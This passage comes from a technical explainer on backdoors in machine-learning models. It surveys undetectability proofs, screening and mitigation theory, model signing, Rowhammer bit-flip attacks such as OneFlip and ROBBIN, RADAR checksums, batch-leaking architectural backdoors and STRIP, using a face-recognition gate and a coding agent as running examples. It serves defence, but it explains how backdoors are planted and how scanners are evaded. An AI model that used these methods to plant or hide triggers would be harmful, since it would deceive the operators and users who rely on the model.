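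4. Reject a model that fails. If there is no alternative, repair it by unlearning, then repeat the search from the beginning instead of testing only the recovered trigger.
5. Compress and convert the model, and repeat the checks that only need outputs on the live type of hardware.
6. Record a cryptographic hash of the approved files, a short code that changes if the files do. Repeat the checks after every update.

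A team that trains its own model has more options:

1. Measure the pipeline's resistance point before training. Convert it into a number of examples and compare it with what one contributor could supply.
2. Search for more resistant settings and check their effect on rare classes.
3. Check any pretrained model that serves as a starting point in the same way as a buyer would.
4. Train a few extra models on the most trusted data. They provide the clean reference that scanners such as DFBScanner need and that a buyer rarely has.
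5. Run the buyer's checks from step 2 onwards on the finished model. If one fails, trace the poisoned data and retrain, since a team with its own pipeline seldom has to rely on a repair.

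## What theory says about inspecting models, screening inputs and neutralising backdoors

An operator who cannot prove that a model is clean can inspect it for a backdoor, screen each input for a trigger, or neutralise any backdoor without finding out whether one exists. Inspection has the weakest theoretical guarantees, because some backdoors are provably undetectable. Screening can succeed where inspection fails, but no efficient screen works for every model. Neutralising has so far been proven to work only for tasks with a simple mathematical structure.

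### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

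They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm has a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which in effect includes every practical scanner. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any such algorithm. Much of modern encryption relies on similar assumptions.

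An inspector with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Under this restriction, an attacker can backdoor any classifier using a digital signature scheme, which lets anyone check a signature but only the holder of a secret key produce one. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. A search through outputs, as in DeBackdoor, would therefore fail however well designed. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training.

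An inspector who can read the weights is better placed to find a backdoor, because the model must contain the signature check. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the check as easy to discover there.

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. The backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who can read all the weights and the training data. The 2022 proofs apply to two simple designs that rely on random weights, namely random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. For the single-layer networks, detecting the backdoor is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of spotting a faint pattern in a few coordinates of high-dimensional noise. Face-recognition systems do not use such networks,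 so we can conclude little about the entry gate from this theorem alone.

### Extensions to practical image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 bring the white-box result closer to deployed models. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that backdoors can be planted undetectably in pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, if sparse PCA is hard. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean reference made by adding random noise to some of the original classifier's weights. They assume that the original classifies nearly all inputs confidently enough that the noise doesn't change its decisions.

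The attack success rate was 93.5–99.6% on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs it averaged 61–75% and varied widely between runs. Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors, scoring each by the share of backdoored models it flagged minus the share of clean reference models it flagged. A perfect detector would score 1 and a random one about 0; the average score was 0.12. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data cut the attack success rate from 60.8% to 21.9% in one case, but left it at 99% or more in two others.

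Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy reference model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because a sound detector must pass any model that makes the same decisions as a clean one. Their argument holds for a detector that may never flag a clean model, but a buyer can accept some false alarms and might reject any model whose weights contain unexplained noise, since honest publishers have little reason to add it. It is unclear how reliably anyone could spot such noise. A drop in accuracy is sometimes another clue. One CIFAR-10 network fell from 86.8% to 78.3%, which a buyer who knew the usual figure might notice, but the vision transformer lost only 0.2 percentage points.

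Eggen and colleagues built their own backdoors into a ResNet18 network and a vision transformer. They conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable but do not prove it. The attacks succeeded 85–100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and classes. In several combinations, the trigger worked nearly as well on the clean model. It made a clean transformer classify cars as trucks 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the backdoored one, so the backdoor added little to an ordinary adversarial example. For one pair of blood-cell types, however, the success rate rose from 0% on the clean model to 89% on the backdoored one.

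Backdoors that provably cannot be detected by reading the weights remain a theoretical threat to language models. Choudhary and colleagues note that a construction exists for arbitrary networks but relies on program obfuscation that is still impractical. The coding agent's owner faces a greater risk from backdoors that current scanners miss, even though nobody has proved them undetectable.

### Screening as a game

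A screen has an easier job than an inspector, because it judges the model's behaviour on one particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse screening as a game. The models are functions that answer 0 or 1, and both players know the class *F* to which they belong, such as all networks with a given architecture. The game goes as follows:

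1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. A random draw from *D* fixes the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker sees *x*\* and chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must disagree with *f* on *x*\*, but may disagree on at most a share ε of the inputs in *D*.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with *x*\*. The defender can read the function in full and see its answers on random inputs, and then accepts or rejects the input.

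The defender wins by accepting the input that came with *f* or rejecting the trigger that came with *f*\*. Guessing wins half the time.

The game draws the trigger *x*\* at random after the attacker has committed to *f*, because otherwise the defender could face an impossible task. Suppose *F* contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew *x*\* in advance could choose an *f* that outputs 1 on *x*\* and an *f*\* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would then almost always receive a function with one exceptional input, along with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0. No method could then distinguish the two functions better than random guessing.

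Real attackers usually choose their triggers, as with the reading glasses, but the theorem does not cover this case. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, study a different game in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker picks the inputs. They point out that neither game is simply harder for the defender than the other.

If computing time is unlimited, the best confidence the defender can achieve in Christiano and colleagues' game is

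max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · ε))

The VC dimension, VC(*F*), measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in *F* can label in every possible way. The class in the example has a VC dimension of 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on more than one input. Θ means the formula is exact only up to a constant factor. Confidence approaches 1 only when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(*F*), so a backdoor that changes fewer ordinary decisions is easier to screen for.

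The defence learns from the model's ordinary behaviour. It takes a random sample of inputs with the model's outputs, uses them to predict what the output for the suspicious input should be, and compares this prediction with the model's actual output. It repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the model's output.

Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and ε is 1 in 100,000. With about 10,000 inputs per sample, there is at most a 10% chance that a sample includes an input on which the backdoor changed the answer. Such a sample could lead to a wrong prediction, but when many samples vote, it is very unlikely that most of them are affected. The prediction method itself errs on at most 0.1% of inputs, which limits false alarms after voting to 0.2%. Larger samples would make the predictions more accurate but would also include more corrupted answers.

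For a neural network, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters. If the VC dimension were 10 million, ε would have to be far below 1 in 10 million. At 100,000 attempts a day, the gate's backdoor would then have to change far less than one ordinary decision every 100 days.

The voting defence may also take too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient screen exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, a screen takes no longer than running the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient screen exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes the computations of practical neural networks.

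The proof combines two cryptographic tools. One is a function with random-looking outputs and a key that computes the function at every input except one, while revealing nothing about the output there. The other is an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Together they let the attacker change the answer to *x*\* so that no defender can efficiently detect the change, even by reading the whole program. This rules out a universal screen, but a screen can still work on models that ordinary training produces. The practical screens for images and text in later sections rely on further assumptions about the trigger.

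### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as washing your hands removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. A global mitigator uses the suspect model to produce a complete clean one. A local mitigator takes a single input and returns the answer a clean model would give, which can require far fewer resources. Either is only useful if it requires fewer resources than training a new model.

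These methods build on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer for any input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs. The attacker can corrupt the model's answers on chosen inputs, but corrupting many random ones would show up in an accuracy test. A local mitigator therefore queries the model on random inputs and doesn't need its answer for the suspicious one.

The simplest case is a task where the correct answer is a linear function of the input, such as a score that adds up weighted measurements. The correct answer then changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the input space. Suppose the correct answer for *x*\* is 10, but a backdoor makes the model output 90. The mitigator picks two random points on a line through *x*\*, at distances 2 and 3 from it in the same direction. The model outputs 14 for the nearer point and 16 for the farther one.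 The output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so at *x*\* it should be 14 − 2 × 2 = 10. Two more lines give 10.1 and 37, the last because one of its points was corrupted. The median of the three results is 10.1.

Extrapolating in this way magnifies small errors. For an input with *n* features, the basic method guarantees an error of at most δ if the model is accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 100 features, a typical error of 0.01 could grow to 20. But the method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with *n*. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend it to polynomials, where errors grow faster. They also give a global mitigator for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. It uses the suspect model to identify which terms of the function matter, then re-estimates their sizes from clean data.

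These guarantees hold however the attacker built the backdoor. They require the model to be accurate on average, which the owner can test, and the true answers to be close to a function of the right kind. The second condition rules out both running examples for now, because the functions that map pixels to a person's identity and a bug report to a correct program are not simple.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input. This works only if the defender knows a limit on how much the trigger changes the input, because an attacker who knows the noise can design a larger trigger. The linear mitigator avoids this by using points from across the input space, where the attacker cannot corrupt much without lowering the model's accuracy.

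They also considered neutralising the attack during training. The provider would prove that it had run the agreed algorithm correctly with random numbers the client could trust. That would block their white-box attack, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach also helps only a client who knows which algorithm to run and is buying only computing power.

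Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection and mitigation for malicious inputs in general. In classification, detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. In generative tasks, where an input can have many correct outputs, they construct examples in which mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible. These examples are artificial, but they give a reason to look for mitigation methods for language models.

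Some tasks allow no defence. Głuch and colleagues construct such a task, for which there is a transferable attack, meaning inputs that look ordinary but cause errors in every model the defender has enough compute to train. They also offer a rule of thumb that where a defence exists, a defender can build it with roughly the square of the attacker's compute.

### Reconstructing a trigger rule from poisoned labels

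The defender is better placed when the attacker can only poison training labels. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who teach a model a rule for recognising triggers, such as a writing style. These attackers can keep making new triggers after the known ones are blocked, so the defender needs to recover the rule. Kaneko proves that a white-box defender can do this from inputs labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor, using no more of them than the attacker used.

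The proof uses the fact that a training procedure that installs the rule from labelled examples also learns the rule from them. The defender can run the same procedure on an equally large set of observations and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient attacker can install it through labels, even by keeping part of it secret.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, a sequence of 16 numbers was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85–93%. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both had about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. For three published attacks based on sentence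 structure, writing style and word statistics, the backdoored models averaged 79–90% and the defenders' models 80–88%.

The theorem does not contradict the 2022 result, because the two assume different attackers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' attacker changes the model directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's attacker can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. An employee who labels photographs for the gate may be limited to changing labels, but the publisher of the coding agent's base model can use all three methods. The theorem also does not cover Lazarus, which edits the weights directly.

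Real deployments often break other conditions of the theorem:

- **Trigger observations.** The defender needs many representative examples of inputs that do and do not activate the backdoor, but before the first attack the operator may have no examples of triggers. Kaneko obtained some by trigger inversion. This worked well when the trigger was a combination of up to eight phrases, and mostly failed with ten. Collecting triggers from live traffic is another option.
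- **A known training procedure.** The proof assumes that the defender can repeat the attacker's training. A buyer of an open-weight model rarely has the full recipe, or the money to repeat pretraining.
- **Information only in the labels.** Attackers may optimise the poisoned inputs themselves against a secret key, which the theorem excludes.
- **A self-contained model.** The theorem does not cover a system that asks an outside server whether an input is a trigger. An agent with internet access could do that.

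Reconstruction lets the defender recognise triggers but does not remove the backdoor, and the theorem does not help the defender discover that a backdoor exists.

### Every defence assumes something about the backdoor

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe a limit that more computing power would not remove. Without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is no different from any other feature a model learns. They pasted hats onto some cat images in the training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards answering "cat". Similarly, adding a tennis ball to an image could make a classifier trained on unpoisoned data label the whole image as a tennis ball.

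The gate could acquire a backdoor in the same way. If the chief executive wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph, the model may learn to rely on them. No method could determine from the photographs alone whether someone had planned this.

Khaddaj and colleagues identify four kinds of assumption behind existing defences, and each has a weakness:

| Assumption | Where it fails |
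|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different from clean ones in the model's internal values | An attacker who knows the defence can make them overlap |
| The trigger has a limited size or shape, as in Neural Cleanse | The trigger can be a natural object, such as a hat |
| Training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones | The attacker can poison images that keep their correct labels |
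| A model can be accurate using only features that appear in many examples | Real tasks also depend on rare features, so the guarantee covers only a few poisoned examples |

A proposed alternative is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning the one for which an extra example changes the model's output most. If this is false, some natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

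An operator can sometimes make an assumption true by limiting an attacker's access. If the gate's owner controls the training code, the random numbers and the stored weights, a dishonest labeller can alter only the photographs and their labels. This rules out the known white-box undetectable backdoors, which all need more access. The coding agent's owner can protect the downloaded weights from later changes but cannot control what the publisher did before the download.

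## Controlling who can change the model and who can send it inputs

An attacker has to change the model and later send it a trigger, and the operator can restrict both. Restrictions on changes must cover everything from the training data to the copy of the model in the running machine's memory. Restrictions on inputs work well against outsiders who are still looking for a weakness, but less well against the person who planted the backdoor, who may need only one attempt.

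### What a signature proves

An operator who downloads a model needs to know that the files are the ones the publisher released. The publisher can show this with a digital signature made with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A model usually consists of many files, so signing only the weights would leave the others unprotected. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation for signing the whole bundle. The signing program computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. To verify the model, the operator's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the list. Any mismatch makes the model invalid. The list can include configuration files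 as well as weights, so verification would also detect an altered chat template if the publisher included the original when signing.

NVIDIA signs every model version in its NGC catalogue in this format, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's model hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

A valid signature identifies who signed the files and proves that they have not changed since, but it does not prove that the model is free of backdoors. Signing mainly prevents a download site, or someone who breaks into it, from altering the model unnoticed. A publisher could still sign a backdoored model, either knowingly or without realizing that the training data contained poisoned web pages. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness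 either.

Signature checking works only if the operator also checks who signed, because an attacker can sign a tampered copy with their own key and the signature will be valid. The operator therefore needs a list of accepted signers for each model. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions, for example, have users specify the IBM identity they expect to find.

CoSAI recommends signing the model as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with it before publication. It also recommends verifying the signature right after download and again just before loading the model into memory. The second check would catch a Lazarus-style edit to the stored weights, unless the attacker could also change the list of accepted signers.

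### Provenance and separation of duties

Signatures can also protect statements about a model. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims, which identify the model's files; provenance claims, which describe the process and data that produced them; and claims about other properties, such as a benchmark score. The signer could be wrong or lying about any of these, so the operator has to decide whom to believe. Provenance claims are most useful after an incident, such as the discovery that a dataset was poisoned, because the operator can look up which models depend on that dataset.

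One signature is not enough for the coding agent, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the publisher's signature no longer matches. The company has to verify the original model, fine-tune it, and then add its own signature to the result, with a record of the base model and the fine-tuning data. It has to do the same when it quantises the model or converts it to another format.

The conversion software also needs protection. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes how a malicious compiler or converter can add hidden logic to a finished model. It cites a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an injected component. A company that signs the converted model without checking the converter may be signing a model that contains a backdoor. The company should pin the converter's version, verify its hash and restrict who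 can replace it.

It is hard to say how common such models are. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner flagged unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models on the download site Hugging Face. Some of the findings resembled architectural backdoors, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them. The scan results are a good reason to verify downloads, but they are a poor estimate of how many models contain backdoors.

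These records don't help much if one person can both plant a backdoor and approve the result. The usual remedy is separation of duties, or splitting a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. At the entry gate, the employee who labels photographs should not be able to approve them for training. The engineer who trains the model should not hold the signing key, and the machine at the gate should be able to read approved models but not replace them.

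A second reviewer would probably catch the attack from the reading-glasses example by comparing each face with the one on the employee's badge, because the poisoned photographs show other people under the chief executive's name. This check does not work if the poisoned photographs keep their correct labels.

### Tampering with a model in memory

A load-time check cannot detect later changes, and a service may run for months between restarts. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors by overwriting a small share of a model's weights while it was running. The attack requires administrator rights on the machine and a copy of the model. Changing 0.002% of the weights was enough in the largest network they tested. For three of their four models, the attack also worked with only 1% of the training data.

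Someone with administrator rights could attack in many other ways, such as replacing the program that opens the gate. Costales and colleagues argue that changing weights is attractive because it is reliable and hard to investigate. Changed weights do not crash the program, and it may be impossible to work out afterwards what the change did.

Other attacks, such as Rowhammer, need far fewer privileges. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. Reading the same rows of cells repeatedly and quickly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip some of their bits. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the same physical machine, for example by renting part of a cloud server, and doesn't have to open the victim's files.

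Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, present OneFlip, which backdoors a model by flipping a single bit. They choose a weight in the last layer that the model barely relies on, then design a trigger that exploits the changed weight. On average, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. Without the flipped bit, the trigger worked less than 15% of the time.

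Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ROBBIN* that OneFlip was less dependable on real hardware, because hammering also flips bits the attacker did not choose. On one of three memory modules, OneFlip's success rate fell to 66.7%, and the model's accuracy fell to 64.2%, a drop that any owner would notice. Their own attack, which first maps which bits flip on a particular module and then builds the backdoor around them, was much more consistent across the three modules.

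All three attacks were tried on CIFAR-10, though on different networks:

| | Access to the machine | What changed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costales and colleagues | Administrator rights | 1,000 weights | 92.8% | 95.0% → 92.2% |
| Li, Meng and colleagues (OneFlip) | Ordinary program | 1 bit | 99.96% | 87.45% → 87.44% |
| Roy and colleagues (ROBBIN) | Ordinary program, plus time to map the memory | Bits in several dozen memory pages | About 90% | 90.2% → about 85% |

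ROBBIN's success rate overstates the effect of the tampering. On one module, the trigger alone fooled an unaltered model 49% of the time and its 8-bit version 62% of the time. The bit flips raised those rates by only 41 and 33 percentage points.

These changes exist only in memory. Roy and colleagues point out that an auditor who reloads the model from disk to run Neural Cleanse will examine a clean copy. Restarting the service removes both the backdoor and the evidence of it. But OneFlip can leave a permanent backdoor if the attacker flips the bit near the end of training, before the owner saves and signs the model.

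### Protecting the weights after loading

The simplest defence against Rowhammer is not to share the machine. A gate model on its own locked-down computer has no other users who could run a hostile program. The coding agent is harder to protect because it has to run commands. If those commands run on the machine that holds the model, a malicious software package could let an attacker run the code needed for Rowhammer. The company should run the agent's commands on separate hardware.

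All three attacks start from a copy of the model, so keeping a custom model secret also helps. Secrecy does not protect it completely, because researchers are working on attacks that don't need a copy, as in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026).

The operating system can protect the weights in memory by marking them read-only once they have loaded. Costales and colleagues note that the weights must still be writable while they load, and that an attacker who can run code inside the model's own process can reverse the setting. Read-only marking also does not stop Rowhammer, which changes bits without issuing a write to the victim's memory.

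**Hardware protection.** Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair small errors. According to Li, Meng and colleagues, it makes Rowhammer harder, but most consumer machines lack it. Attackers can also corrupt the extra bits. Many memory modules refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows, but attackers have found access patterns that get around this.

**Avoiding weak memory.** Roy and colleagues suggest mapping the vulnerable memory pages, as the attacker in their paper does, and keeping the model's weights off them. On the module where they tried this, the attack success rate fell to what the trigger achieved on its own. On the three modules they tested, between 7% and 61% of pages were vulnerable, so an operator might have to set aside more than half the memory. Avoiding only the worst pages would set aside less memory, but they have not tested this against an attacker who adapts.

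**Retraining** a model changes its weights, which lowers the average success rate of an attack planned for the old ones. After Li, Meng and colleagues retrained their models, OneFlip's mean success rate fell to between 1% and 13%. Some combinations of bit and trigger still worked about 99% of the time, but the attacker would first have to find one.

**Run-time checksums.** A checksum is a short value calculated from data, and a change in it shows that the data has changed. Checking every few hours gives an attacker time to flip a bit, use the backdoor and leave before the next check. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) avoids this delay by checking the weights every time the processor fetches them for a calculation.

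RADAR divides the 8-bit weights of each layer into groups and adds up each group. From the sum *M* it keeps two bits:

*S*(A) = ⌊*M* / 256⌋ mod 2 and *S*(B) = ⌊*M* / 128⌋ mod 2

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight does the most damage. It changes the weight's value by 128, which always reverses *S*(B). For example, if a flip raises a group's sum from 300 to 428, *S*(B) changes from 0 to 1. Two flips in the same direction cancel out in *S*(B) but reverse *S*(A). Two flips in opposite directions leave the sum unchanged, so RADAR makes such pairs hard to arrange by adding or subtracting each weight according to a secret key and by grouping weights that lie far apart in memory. The correct values of *S*(A) and *S*(B) stay on the processor chip, where Rowhammer cannot reach them.

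Flipping ten well-chosen bits lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten flips, then set every weight in the affected groups to zero. This restored accuracy to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. With groups of 512, checking added 1.8% to the running time and needed 5.6 kilobytes of storage. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard and more thorough type of checksum, added 9.7% and needed 36.4 kilobytes.

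Li, Rakin and colleagues tested attacks that ruin a model's accuracy, and backdoor attacks may differ. Nearly all the flips they studied hit the top bit of an 8-bit weight, whereas OneFlip targets 32-bit weights, for which RADAR's two bits were not designed. A cyclic redundancy check detects any single flipped bit in either format. The gate handles little more than one person per second, so it has time for this slower check. It also doesn't need to keep running with some weights set to zero, because it can send people to a guard while it saves a copy of the memory for investigators and reloads the signed model.

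RADAR also assumes that the attacker cannot control the operating system. An attacker with administrator rights could switch the check off. The operator can make this harder by running the check from separate hardware, but the more basic precaution is to give very few people administrator rights and to log what they do.

Operators can also send the live model a fixed set of test images every hour, which takes fewer resources. With enough images, this would reveal ROBBIN's accuracy loss of about five percentage points, but it would almost certainly miss OneFlip.

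### Authentication, rate limits and lockout

Authentication establishes who is sending an input. At the gate, it can also narrow the model's task. With only a camera, the model has to identify each employee by face, and anyone wearing the glasses that trigger the backdoor can pass as the chief executive. When employees scan a badge first, the model only confirms that the face belongs to the badge's owner, so an attacker needs the chief executive's badge as well as the glasses.

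Badges also make failed attempts visible. Suppose an employee tries the glasses at a gate without badges and the trigger fails. The model recognises the employee as usual and opens the gate, so the system has no failed attempt to record. If the gate requires a badge and the employee presents the chief executive's, the same failure produces a mismatch between badge and face that the system can record.

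The lockout that Evtimov and colleagues recommend is triggered by failed attempts, so it rarely stops an attacker whose trigger works 90% of the time. A strict limit on attempts is more useful against a less reliable trigger. If poor lighting reduced the success rate to 30%, an attacker allowed three attempts would have a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 30% for a single attempt. But locking people out after one mismatch would also stop many honest employees.

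Rate limits cap the number of inputs one sender can submit in a given time. They mainly hinder people who did not plant the backdoor but hope to find one. DeBackdoor's search, with 32 images and 10,000 steps, takes about 320,000 queries per label. At 1,000 queries a day, an outsider would need 320 days per label. The limit should apply to something that is hard to duplicate, such as a verified employee account, because an attacker can open many free accounts. Returning only the final answer, without probabilities, would prevent DeBackdoor's search.

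Evtimov and colleagues also mention a defence that looks for series of similar queries, which attackers use to work out how small changes to an input affect the output. An attacker who has planted a backdoor does not need to send such a series, unless they have tampered with a retrained model in memory and must now find out which trigger works. In that case, lockout and query monitoring could detect the failed tests.

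### Trusted cameras and separate text sources

An attacker who can upload an image file controls every pixel and can use a trigger that no real object could produce. Evtimov and colleagues found that many deployed systems do not give attackers this access. Without it, an attacker has to build a physical object or project an image, which takes more skill and money. The gate should therefore accept images only from its own camera, over a connection that verifies the camera's identity. Otherwise, someone with access to the cable could feed in a prepared file.

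A trusted camera would probably make the three memory attacks much harder to use at the gate. Their image triggers were all digital, and it is unclear whether an attacker could reproduce them in front of a camera. ROBBIN's trigger also had to fill the bottom-right corner of the picture. A trusted camera does not stop the reading-glasses attack, because the attacker trained that backdoor on photographs of a real object.

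A second type of sensor would help more. Evtimov and colleagues note that objects made to fool depth sensors are more conspicuous and harder to manufacture. A depth sensor also helps against backdoors in particular, because glasses that trigger the image model should have no special effect on a separate depth model, unless the same dishonest employee prepared the training data for both.

Trusted capture also has to guard against copies, such as a printed face or a recorded voice. Evtimov and colleagues argue that systems should reject copies before the main model processes them. They attribute the weakness of existing detectors partly to a shortage of examples. In 2020 the standard dataset for detecting fake recordings had 18,000 utterances, compared with more than 65,000 in a common transcription dataset.

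Authenticating the user solves only a small part of the problem for the coding agent, because strangers write much of what it reads. The system around the agent should record the source of every piece of text and use that record to decide what the agent may read for each task. For instance, it could allow reviewed code from the company's own repositories by default and require approval for public bug reports and unfamiliar websites.

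The system has to enforce source controls before text reaches the model. Labelling a passage as untrusted and telling the model to be careful does not protect a backdoored model, because a trigger can work whatever label surrounds it. Source controls also fail if the trigger is in an approved source, where an attacker can place it by getting one comment through code review.

### Isolating users who share a batch

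Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows that a backdoor in the model's architecture can break this separation. The attacker must alter the architecture before deployment and then send a request containing the trigger that is processed in the same batch as the victim's.

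Two versions of the attack copy data directly between users. One gives the attacker the victim's answer, and the other replaces the victim's answer with one the attacker chose. Both always work once triggered. A third version changes the model's internal values to steer what it writes. On three language models, the most effective placement made the model repeat a user's prompt in 88–100% of tests, compared with 5–8% for the unmodified models. The attacker cannot normally choose whose request shares the batch, so the attack is better suited to collecting data from strangers than to targeting one person.

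Authenticating and screening one user's requests therefore does not protect that user from a trigger in someone else's. If several gates at a site share a server, an accomplice at one gate could in principle change the result at another.

Unlike most backdoors, this kind can be proven absent. Küchler and colleagues' checker follows each user's data through the model's graph of operations without running the model on real inputs. It gives every user a number and, for each value in the calculation, records the lowest and highest numbers among the users whose data could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, the checker keeps the lower minimum and the higher maximum. A result marked (3, 3) depends only on user 3. A result marked (2, 5) depends on at least two users, so the model may leak data between them. Keeping two numbers instead of a full list of users makes the check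 practical for large models, and none of the models took more than 30 minutes to check.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of leaks within a batch and found leaks in 269. The leaks were accidental and would probably be hard to exploit. They came from a form of quantisation that sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's input slightly affects the rounding for everyone in the batch. The checker reached neither result for the other 1,050. It needs fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation in the model, and it handles only the ONNX file format.

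A proof covers only the input sizes tested, so the operator has to check every version in use. It holds only if the compiler and the server software work correctly, and it does not cover leaks through timing. A model can pass the check and still contain an ordinary backdoor that affects only the attacker's own request. If the checker cannot analyse a model, the operator can process each user's requests separately, which makes the service slower or more expensive.

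## Screening the inputs of image and audio classifiers

Run-time screens for classifiers very reliably catch simple triggers, such as a patch in an image or a tone in a recording, even when the defender doesn't know the trigger in advance. They are weaker against triggers that work only on some inputs, change from one input to the next, or look like natural features. Most screens depend on the trigger overpowering the rest of the input, which these triggers often don't do.

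Some screening methods alter the input and check how the model's output changes. Others find the part of an image that determines the label, compare the model with an altered copy, or examine how the model's layers process the input. Which methods an owner can use depends on their access to the model. The company that trained the entry gate's classifier could use any of them, while a company that bought a program it can't look inside could use only those that need just the model's outputs.

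### Blending the input with clean images

A trigger that makes a model recognise any face as the chief executive will often still do so after the screen mixes the photograph with a picture of someone else. A clean photograph has no such hold over the model. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a screen on this difference. It blends the incoming image with *N* clean images, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. For blend *n*, the model gives each label *i* a probability *y*ᵢ, and the screen computes the entropy of these probabilities:

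*H*ₙ = −Σ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ

Entropy measures how undecided the model is. It is 1 if the model is split evenly between two labels, and 0.08 if it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%. The screen then averages over the blends:

*H* = (1/*N*) Σ *H*ₙ

STRIP flags the input if *H* is at or below a threshold. *H* measures how uncertain the model is about each blend but ignores how much its predictions differ between blends. If the model confidently assigned a clean image's blends to ten different people, *H* would also be close to zero, and STRIP would wrongly flag the image.

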